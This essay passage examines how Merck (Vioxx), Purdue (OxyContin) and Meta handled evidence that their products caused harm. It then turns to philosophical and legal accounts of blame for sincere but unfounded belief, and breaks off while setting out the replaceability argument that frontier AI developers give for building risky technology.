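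In a trial called VIGOR, Merck tested whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Those on Vioxx had about half as many of these problems, but several times as many heart attacks. When *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, the article gave the heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen.

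Berman (2021), a severe critic of everyone involved, points out in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the article comparing Vioxx with naproxen switched the direction of its comparison. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. Saying that naproxen patients had a fifth of the risk is arithmetically the same as saying that Vioxx patients had five times the risk, but it makes naproxen sound good instead of making Vioxx sound dangerous.

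Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks between the Vioxx and naproxen groups in the VIGOR trial to naproxen. Naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump together, much as aspirin does, so it might have prevented heart attacks while Vioxx had no effect on them. The other possibility was that Vioxx caused heart attacks, because it reduces a substance that discourages clots but not one that encourages them. VIGOR had no group taking a placebo (a dummy pill), so researchers could not tell from the trial which explanation was right.

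*Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), the journal editors' warning about the article, gave the heart attack counts both as the authors had submitted them and with three heart attacks they had left out. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts. If Vioxx was harmless and patients on it had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, naproxen must have prevented four out of five of the heart attacks its patients would otherwise have had.

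| Data | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Ratio (95% margin of error) | Cut in heart attacks needed from naproxen | Cut needed at the low end of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 76% | 28% |
| With the three omitted | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) | 80% | 40% |

In a large trial of American doctors published in 1989, aspirin cut heart attacks by 44%. So the naproxen explanation wasn't absurd in 2000, but it could be true only if naproxen was nearly twice as effective as aspirin's best result, or if it was about as effective as aspirin and chance also played a large part. Leaving out the three heart attacks made the explanation a little easier to believe.

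Some outsiders took seriously the idea that naproxen protected the heart. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), objected that no placebo-controlled trial had shown this. But when the FDA put the results to a panel of experts in February 2001, the cardiologist Steven Nissen thought they suggested at least some protection from naproxen. He also said the panel should be careful not to overstate the risk from Vioxx. The FDA had granted conflict-of-interest waivers to five of the experts, including Nissen, so the panel's reaction is imperfect evidence of how a disinterested reader would have seen the data.

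More data made the explanation that naproxen prevented heart attacks much weaker. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues pooled the trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib) in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004). By the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. If naproxen's protection were the cause, the gap should have disappeared in trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo or another painkiller, but there was little sign that it did. This was a weak test, though, because there were only 52 heart attacks. Observational studies suggested that naproxen cut heart attacks by about 14%. At that rate, the naproxen group in the VIGOR trial would have had about five heart attacks without the drug instead of four, far fewer than the 20 in the Vioxx group.

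### What people at Merck knew

In March 2000, soon after the results of the VIGOR trial of Vioxx came in, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, emailed colleagues that the heart problems were clearly there. He thought the way the drug worked was causing them, as Merck's scientists had feared. The Wall Street Journal reported the email in 2004. Scolnick later testified that he had changed his mind after looking at other trials, in which people on Vioxx had no more heart attacks than people on a placebo.

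He may have changed his mind honestly or through motivated reasoning, since the other trials gave him a respectable reason to drop an unwelcome conclusion. Either way, the email rules out the defence that nobody at Merck had thought of the alternative.

Merck's handling of the data is harder to excuse. An internal memo from July 2000 showed that at least two of the article's authors knew about the three missing heart attacks more than four months before publication. Curfman and colleagues also learned from a computer disk that someone had deleted other data on heart problems two days before the authors first submitted the article. The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after a preset cut-off date and that including them didn't change the conclusions. But the trial kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx looked good, for a month after it stopped counting heart attacks.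 Counting benefits for longer than harms tends to make a drug look better than it is, even if nobody intends that.

Some of the trials that seemed reassuring about heart attacks involved people with Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of how companies and researchers withhold results, describes what Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal later found in documents from the lawsuits. In April 2001, Merck's analysis of two Alzheimer's trials showed significantly more deaths on Vioxx. The company did not promptly tell the FDA or publish the analysis, and the published articles called the drug "well tolerated". Deaths from all causes don't prove that Vioxx damaged the heart, but anyone reassured by the heart attack figures in those trials should also have reported the deaths.

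Some people whose names were on the research had not seen the evidence. Merck ran another trial, ADVANTAGE, and left some of the deaths out of the published paper. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article about companies that write papers for academics to sign, quotes the ADVANTAGE paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial and wrote the first draft. Lisse relied on the heart data that Merck gave him. He could have been sincere and still have misled the doctors who read the paper, much like the tobacco press officer who had never met the chemist.

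The clearest evidence came from a trial that Merck had started to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. It gave about 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo and excluded anyone with known heart disease. In the Vioxx group, 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, about 16 more people per 1,000 than in the placebo group. Because the comparison was with a placebo, the difference could not be explained by naproxen protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

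This fits Kunda's view that strong evidence can end motivated reasoning. It also fits a company that had known the truth for years and withdrew the drug when denial became too damaging.

Motivated reasoning plausibly explains how Merck's scientists first read the VIGOR trial, when the evidence was thin and the alternative explanation was respectable. It explains the missing heart attacks and unreported deaths less well, because people had figures that readers did not. Neither case shows that good intentions were to blame, since billions of dollars in sales were also a motive for the same reading.

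### Merck's good works

Merck had an unusually good reputation. George W. Merck, who ran the company, said in 1950 that medicine was for people, not for profits. In 1987 the company promised to give away its drug for river blindness, a parasitic disease that mostly affects poor people in Africa, for as long as anyone needed it. Even after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Heinley (2006) replied to a critic on the company's behalf, in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, that Merck was known as a company that "puts patients first".

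Merck's donations can't by themselves explain why the company handled the VIGOR trial badly, because they began 13 years before it and continued throughout. The chief executive who approved them had retired by 1994. For the donations to have licensed carelessness, the scientists reading the VIGOR results would have had to take credit for their former boss's decision, and experiments on whether employees do that gave opposite results.

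People also remember the two stories together because they contrast so sharply. A fair test would compare drug companies with and without a charitable record that faced similar warnings. Within Merck, researchers could look for messages in which people treated the company's character as a reason to doubt the danger or skip a check. Such reasoning would be closer to a mission halo than to moral licensing.

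### Who pays for the research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers comparing studies paid for by the makers of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The review was published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

Studies with industry funding were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product on each measure, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies would find that it worked and 67 would reach a favourable conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low quality.

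The ratio for harms was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and the margin of error ran from 0.64 to 2.93. The review therefore doesn't show whether sponsored studies make products look safer.

Companies may get better results partly because they pay to test products that already look promising. That wouldn't explain the finding that conclusions matched the results less often in industry studies (a ratio of 0.83). Industry trials weren't obviously sloppier, and they were more likely to report adequate blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. The bias seems to enter through choices that standard quality checks miss. VIGOR shows how this could happen. It was a large, randomised, double-blind trial, but the choice of comparison drug left Merck with a convenient explanation.

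The Cochrane review measures the effect of who funds the research, regardless of motive, so a company that wants to cure arthritis counts the same as one that cares only about its share price. Cochrane has not replaced the 2017 version, whose searches ended in 2015, so the review may not reflect any effect of newer rules on registering trials and disclosing interests.

### Purdue and the relief of pain

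Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996, when many pain specialists believed that doctors were leaving patients in pain because they exaggerated the risk of addiction. The specialists were partly right, especially about people dying of cancer. Purdue could therefore present selling its drug to more people as a kindness to patients.

The reassurance that addiction was rare often rested on a one-paragraph letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in 1980. In the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one narcotic, they found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it, or about 0.03%. But hospital staff controlled the doses, and the letter had no data on people taking opioids at home for months or years. In 2017, Pamela Leung and colleagues found 608 articles that cited the letter. About 72% used it as evidence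 that addiction was rare, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital.

Many of those who repeated the claim had probably never read the letter. A doctor who wanted to relieve pain and saw the figure in several articles could honestly have thought that several studies supported it. That doctor is more like the engineer who runs ten trials than the one who explains away 13 failures, because the doctor believed a low estimate without checking how little evidence supported it.

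The idea of pseudoaddiction also affected how doctors interpreted warning signs of addiction in their patients. David Weissman and David Haddox introduced the term in a 1989 report on one patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia. They argued that someone who keeps demanding more of a drug may look addicted but actually have untreated pain. Haddox later worked for Purdue, which promoted the idea.

Patients in severe pain do ask for more relief, so such a request can be a sign of either pain or addiction. The suggested remedy, a higher dose, doesn't show which it is, because it can calm the patient in both cases. A doctor who sees the patient calm down may still conclude that the cause was pain. A 2015 review by Marion Greene and Andrew Chambers found 224 articles that discussed pseudoaddiction and none that had tested whether it existed.

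Purdue's criminal record suggests deliberate deception, not just wishful thinking. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to marketing OxyContin, with intent to defraud or mislead, as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser offence that did not require them to have known about the misleading marketing. In 2020 Purdue itself admitted to three felonies. According to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026), it had marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers even though it had good reason to suspect that they were prescribing them without a legitimate medical purpose. It also paid kickbacks to doctors and misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep the drugs off the black market.

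A sincere belief that addiction is rare among pain patients can't excuse any of this, because these prescribers apparently weren't treating pain. The early enthusiasm for opioids may have been partly an honest mistake, particularly among doctors outside Purdue. The company's later conduct was deceit, and relieving pain served at most as a moral justification for it.

On 28 April 2026, a federal court sentenced Purdue to pay a $3.544 billion fine and forfeit $2 billion, though the bankruptcy greatly reduces what the government will collect. Three days later, a $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, took effect. Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which belongs to a non-profit foundation and is not allowed to market opioids. Colliander (2026) reports in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* that prosecutors have charged no member of the family.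 By May, about 40% of the claims from individual victims had failed. In late October, a judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which would help fund the settlement, and Sackler planned to appeal.

The settlement also requires Purdue and the Sacklers to publish more than 30 million documents, according to the California Attorney General's announcement (2026). Researchers could use them to compare what Purdue's medical staff told one another about addiction with what its sales staff told doctors. They could also see whether and when the people who called addiction rare stopped believing it.

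## How did social media companies treat evidence that their products did harm?

On 18 June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at Facebook (now Meta), posted a memo to staff titled "The Ugly". He accepted that connecting people could lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack, but wrote, "And still we connect people." He argued that the company's stated purpose of connecting people justified everything it did to grow, including "questionable contact importing practices".

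*Growth at Any Cost* (Mac, Warzel and Kantrowitz, 2018) published the full text of Bosworth's memo. Bosworth named deaths as a possible consequence and said the company should carry on, so the memo shows a high tolerance for risk rather than an underestimate of it. This is moral justification rather than moral licensing, because Bosworth presented growth itself as the good deed. He said Facebook didn't pursue it "for our stock price (ha!)".

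He also wrote that anything that connected more people more often was "*de facto* good", and that in this area "the metrics do tell the true story". Someone who believed that would have little reason to check how those connections affected people.

When the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it and had meant to provoke a debate, according to BuzzFeed News' *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that he and most people at Facebook had disagreed with it strongly, and that "We've never believed the ends justify the means". Both men were speaking during a scandal over misuse of Facebook's data, so they had a strong reason to disown the memo. Former staff gave different accounts of how it was received. One told Mac and colleagues that it was among Bosworth's least popular posts, and another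 called it "super popular internally". The memo shows that a senior person could make this argument at Facebook, but not how many of his colleagues believed it.

### The 2018 news feed

Zuckerberg also said that Facebook had changed its mission in 2017 because connecting people was not enough and it had to bring them closer together. In January 2018 he announced that the news feed, the personalised stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, would now favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and articles from publishers.

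This was based on research that Ginsberg and Burke (2017), two of Facebook's own researchers, had summarized a few weeks earlier in *Hard Questions*. They wrote that people tended to feel worse after passively reading and better after exchanging messages and comments with friends. Zuckerberg told users he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. He was already accepting some decline. Fortune (2018) reports that changes to the feed had cut time spent on the site by roughly 5%.

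Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to show that the company was also motivated by falling engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had dropped throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. In an internal training video, an employee gave both reasons: an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and the worry that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

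To measure meaningful interaction, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. It then adjusted the score for how closely the people involved were connected. The posts below are invented, and their totals leave out that adjustment.

| | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point each) | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions (5 points each) | 4 | 20 |
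| Significant comments (30 points each) | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 720 |

The insult scores four times as much as the photo, although the photo drew more responses. An angry comment gets as many points as a kind one.

In the summer of 2018, within months of the change to the feed, many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. In 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team blamed the new feed for its own shift from 50% negative posts to 80%. Peretti and the party had their own reasons to blame Facebook, and the company replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. But Facebook had better evidence from its own tests. It had been boosting posts that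 it predicted long chains of people would reshare, and reducing that boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content.

Facebook reduced the boost for those subjects in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the score for meaningful social interactions). In August 2021, Facebook announced a broader move away from such signals for political posts.

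Uncertainty explains the launch fairly well. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had hoped to bring people together and didn't understand how the change might backfire on such a complex platform. But by 2020 Zuckerberg had heard the warnings and seen a remedy, and he limited how much engagement he would give up for it. This was risk tolerance again, and commercial interest best explains it. Good intentions may have made the choice easier, because the score he was protecting, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was named after the benefit it was supposed to measure. Anyone who took the name at face value could see a fall in MSI as a loss to users as well as to the business, much as Bosworth had trusted the metrics to give a true picture. But users had said in surveys that their feeds were worse, and those answers measured more directly whether the change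 had helped them.

Facebook also seems to have looked less hard for harm than it could have. The Week's *Facebook's internal research warned about polarization* describes a 2018 presentation in which staff warned that the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Executives then largely shelved the research.

### Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook had hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. When the assessment came out that November, Facebook conceded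 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

Facebook's main failure in Myanmar was not looking for harm. A 2018 Reuters investigation found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese, and the UN mission complained that the company couldn't supply figures on hate speech in the country. Like the engineer who runs ten trials of the pump software instead of 300, Facebook could honestly report seeing few problems. But ignorance is a poor excuse for the later years, because researchers and activists had warned the company well before 2017.

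Facebook earned little money in Myanmar, though it wanted to grow there, so profit explains the lack of checking for harm there less directly than it explains the feed. Facebook's managers may have thought checking was unnecessary because they believed connection was good in itself, but neither investigation established what they were thinking. By 2020, Myanmar was one of the few countries where Facebook was more widely reducing the boost it gave to reshared posts.

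### What Instagram's researchers asked teenagers

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research on Instagram that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left. One slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to another slide, 13% of British and 6% of American teenage users who had had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram.

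The researchers had asked teenagers who said they had a problem whether Instagram made it better or worse, so the "one in three" applied to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If 400 of 1,000 girls felt that way, about 130 of the 1,000 would have said that Instagram made it worse. The research had no comparison group of similar girls who didn't use Instagram, and people are often wrong about what causes their moods. It could therefore show that many teenagers blamed Instagram, but not that they were right.

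Facebook replied that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers, and that about 1% of everyone in the survey had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Facebook's criticism of the slide was fair. Its own researchers had overstated the harm, which shows that people inside a company do not always shade their findings in its favour. But the company's favourable findings came from the same kind of question as the unfavourable ones and have the same weakness. Facebook discounted the warnings more than the reassurances, as the engineer with four reports did when she lowered her estimate from 10% to 2.7%. Because Facebook was replying publicly to a scandal, this could as easily be public relations as motivated reasoning. Neither the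 slides nor the reply shows what the executives privately thought the risk was.

### How much harm does social media do to teenagers?

Outside researchers also disagree about whether social media harms teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most studies find small or no associations, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more.

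Studies that follow the same children over time help with that objection. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from age nine or ten. When a child's use of social media rose above its usual level, symptoms of depression tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester also followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Neither study could rule out the effects of other changes in a child's life, such as a new school.

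Experiments can rule those out, but the largest ones have involved adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), working with Meta, paid about 35,000 people to stay off Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election. People who stayed off for six weeks were slightly happier and less anxious and depressed than those who stayed off for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

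A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to some users. If leaving Instagram helped one user in 25 by a full standard deviation and did nothing for everyone else, the average improvement would also be 0.04 standard deviations. Among hundreds of millions of users, one in 25 is millions of people. An honest executive could therefore have concluded from this evidence that Instagram does little harm to most teenagers, a colleague could have concluded that it does a lot of harm to some, and both could have been right. By the 1990s, there was far less room for honest disagreement about cigarettes.

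### What the trials brought out

In 2020 Meta ran a smaller experiment of its own, Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to documents that American school districts cite in a lawsuit. The districts claim that Meta then stopped the work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company (Carrier Management, 2025). One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on how much people compared themselves with others. Another feared that Meta would look like the tobacco companies, "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and then keeping quiet.

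Meta says it stopped Project Mercury because the method was flawed. The objection is reasonable, since participants know whether they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But the flaw was a reason to run a better experiment, and Meta did help Allcott's team run a larger and longer one that year. That counts against the idea that Meta wanted no answer at all. If the districts are right about Project Mercury, the company ran fewer tests after a result it disliked, and commercial interest would explain that more simply than good intentions.

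Juries reached the first two verdicts on harm to young people from social media in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million plus $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, arguing that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube planned to appeal, and Meta said it would also fight the New Mexico verdict. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people, according to the Associated Press'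 *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

Most of the later cases ended in settlements. The largest, between Meta and 47 states, stopped a federal trial in August (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial had barely begun when Meta settled on 30 October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap, the maker of Snapchat and the last defendant, settled three days later (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

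A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and well-meaning people can fail in that way. Punitive damages in California also require malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. The Los Angeles jury therefore thought the conduct was worse than an honest mistake. However, the jury was judging one woman's case, and its verdict doesn't settle the scientific dispute.

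The documents are better evidence of what people believed, although the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which ones to quote. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) takes its title from a message in which a Meta researcher allegedly told a colleague that Instagram was a drug. The school districts also say that Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use in 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems in 3.1%. Zuckerberg reportedly pointed out that 3% of billions of users would still be millions of people. If that account is right, he understood the scale of the problem. The company's published research gave only the 3.1%, as an upper limit on problematic use in the United States. Leaving out the mild cases might be defensible if they were trivial, but readers could not judge that for themselves.

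Other documents concern outside checks by parents and researchers. In a 2016 email about teenagers' live videos, Zuckerberg wrote that telling their parents "will probably ruin the product from the start". The reason he gave was the product's success, though teenagers do have some claim to privacy from their parents. When outside researchers later set up teenage Instagram accounts and reported that the app recommended sexual and self-harm content to them, Meta called their report "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to Fortune (2026). Companies are entitled to dispute bad research, but the researchers' method was easy to copy, so Meta's response should be judged by whether it repeated the test.

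The head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, may sincerely believe in social media as a way to connect people. In testimony for the New Mexico trial, he described how it connects his relatives on different continents, Fortune (2026) reports. At the federal trial, lawyers for the states showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical information about teenagers' safety before it reached him. Mosseri still defended Meta's openness with users, MLex (2026) reports. If the employees were right, he could have honestly given the public a lower estimate of the harm to teenagers than his staff would have, because the lawyers had withheld information from him. Comparing the unredacted documents with his public statements at the time would show how much difference the redactions made.

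## When do good intentions excuse building something dangerous?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. People had suggested that the ship might not be seaworthy. These doubts made him unhappy, and he wondered whether to pay for an expensive overhaul. But he told himself that the ship had survived many voyages and storms, that Providence would protect the families on board, and that it was ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sailed, he sincerely believed it was safe and wished the passengers well. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

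Clifford held the owner guilty of their deaths. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Other people's lives depended on whether the owner was right about the ship.
2. People have a right to a belief only if they have earned it by looking fairly at the evidence.
3. The owner had reasons to doubt the ship, and he stifled his doubts instead of having her inspected.
4. So he had no right to believe she was safe "on such evidence as was before him".
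5. He talked himself into the belief knowingly and willingly, so he is responsible for holding it.
6. His sincerity therefore does not excuse him.

Clifford then asks whether the owner would be less guilty if the ship had been sound and had arrived safely, and answers "Not one jot". The owner would have been lucky, but he would still have risked the passengers' lives without good grounds for believing the ship was safe.

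The ship's record was the shipowner's best evidence, but it was weaker than it looked. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for estimating the risk of something that hasn't happened yet, 30 safe voyages show only that the chance of sinking on each was probably below 10%. Ships also get more dangerous as they age.

Clifford's shipowner also saved money by not inspecting the ship, so his case doesn't show whether good intentions alone would be an excuse. Clifford's other example is a better test. Some people on an island became convinced that followers of a certain religion were stealing children, and publicly accused respected citizens. A commission found that the accused were innocent and that the accusers could easily have learned this. The accusers were sincere and conscientious, and Clifford mentions no profit, but he judges them just as he judges the shipowner.

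One could object that the owner's fault lay in what he did, not in what he believed. He could have been certain that the ship was sound and still had her inspected, because so many lives were at stake. Clifford agrees that this was his duty, but doubts that he could have done it well, because someone who already holds a belief, or even wants to, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. The experiments on motivated reasoning mostly support Clifford, and they suggest that somebody else should inspect the ship.

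Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The philosopher William James replied in 1896 that some decisions can't wait for the evidence. But the shipowner could have waited, so one can condemn him without accepting Clifford's rule. Clifford himself allowed that people must often act on probabilities, and that they sometimes get evidence by acting.

Clifford's standard also applies to AI developers who say openly that their technology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's leaders, for example, acknowledge the danger, whereas Clifford's shipowner convinced himself that his ship was safe. But they would still need sufficient evidence for their belief that the world is safer with Anthropic building AI than without it.

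### Blame for not knowing

In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. A recent journal article had warned of the danger, but he hadn't read it. When he treats the baby, he is doing his best with what he knows. If he is at fault, it is for not reading the article earlier, which Smith calls a "benighting act" because it leaves him ignorant of the danger.

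It is less clear whether the doctor is also to blame for the injury. Suppose a second doctor skipped the same article but never had to treat such a baby. The two were equally careless, and only luck separates them. Clifford held the shipowner just as guilty if the ship arrived safely, so he would probably have judged the two doctors alike.

Gideon Rosen argued in papers from 2003 and 2004 that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for harm they did unknowingly. A doctor who didn't know he was doing harm is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. If he left a medical journal unread because he thought he was up to date, he didn't know he was doing wrong then either, and we have to look for an earlier fault. The search ends only at a moment when he knew what he ought to do and chose not to do it. Rosen thinks such moments are very hard to identify.

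The shipowner would be to blame even on Rosen's view, provided he knew it was wrong to talk himself out of his doubts. But people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning. If the engineer from the drug-pump example sincerely finds fault with 13 of her 15 failed trials, Rosen might have to call her blameless.

William FitzPatrick argued in 2008 that people can be blameworthy for their ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong in becoming or staying ignorant. It is enough that the ignorance comes from faults, such as overconfidence or laziness, that they could reasonably be expected to correct. That seems the better standard for people in charge of dangerous projects, because finding out about the danger is part of their job.

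Writing about a bias also makes it harder to plead ignorance of it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why it expected rapid progress in AI and added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". That caveat is about how fast AI will advance, not how careful Anthropic is, but people who suspect their work has biased one of these judgments have good reason to check the other.

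### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers settle this question, so they sort wrongdoers by state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many American states have partly adopted, separates people who want a harm from those who knowingly risk it and those who should have noticed the risk. The table applies these categories to the engineer, whose software carries a true risk of 5%.

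| Category | State of mind | The engineer | Does meaning well help her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | She wants the harm | She launches the software to hurt patients | Yes, it means she lacked this intent |
| Recklessness | She knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | She knows the risk is 5% and launches anyway | Only if the expected benefits justify the risk |
| Negligence | She misses a serious risk that a careful person would have seen | She explains the failures away and believes the risk is 0.7% | No |

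The shipowner began by worrying about a risk and ended up sincerely believing there was none. Under these rules, this self-deception could reduce his offence from recklessness to negligence, which criminal courts usually punish less severely or not at all. Courts partly close this gap with the idea of wilful blindness, treating people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they knew. That would cover an engineer who cancels a test because she fears the result, but it fits less well if she runs the test and honestly misreads it.

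Civil courts have long refused to accept sincerity as a defence to negligence. In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment, but the court judged him by what a prudent man would have done.

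In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose delaying the pump software to fix the fault would cost $1 million, counting the patients who would suffer dosing errors in the meantime, and each serious injury counts as a loss of $500,000. If the risk is 5% at each of 200 hospitals, the engineer should expect ten injuries, or $5 million in losses, so she should delay. At her own estimate of 0.7%, she expects 1.4 injuries, or $700,000, and launching looks reasonable. A court would use the risk that a careful engineer would have found.

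### Harm as a side effect

Many people feel that aiming at a harm is morally different from merely foreseeing it. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, is an attempt to specify when the difference matters. It permits an act with a harmful side effect if four conditions hold: the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good result, the harm is not their means of achieving it, and the good is large enough to justify the harm. The standard example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. The doctrine may permit this, but it forbids killing the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering.

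An engineer who launches the software while knowing the true risk meets the first three conditions. She wants to prevent dosing errors, and the injuries do nothing to help her do that. The fourth condition is that the benefit must be large enough to justify the risk, and judging that takes an accurate estimate of the risk. If her hopes for the software have lowered her estimate, she will think she meets this condition when she doesn't. Many versions of the doctrine also require people to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm, so skipping tests would count against her even if the launch were justified.

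AI developers likewise don't want a catastrophe, and one wouldn't help them achieve their aims. The doctrine of double effect therefore distinguishes them from someone who builds a weapon intending to use it, but it doesn't establish how much danger they may impose on everyone else. Most people exposed to the risks of AI never chose to be, whereas the emigrants at least chose to board the ship, though nobody told them what its owner knew.

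### The replaceability argument

The replaceability argument is the claim that building a dangerous thing is acceptable because someone less careful would otherwise build it. Frontier AI companies rely on this defense more than on the claim that their technology is harmless, which they seldom make.

Sam Altman made an early version of the argument from inevitability in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, some months before OpenAI existed. The email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, said it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", Altman continued, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Six years later, several people left OpenAI to found Anthropic on similar grounds. Anthropic's bet, as Askell and colleagues describe it in Claude's constitution, starts from the same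 premise, "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology is coming whether or not we build it.
2. We would build it more carefully than whoever would take our place.
3. Being at the front lets us do safety research and influence the rules in ways we otherwise couldn't.
4. By joining, we don't speed up the race enough to cancel those gains.

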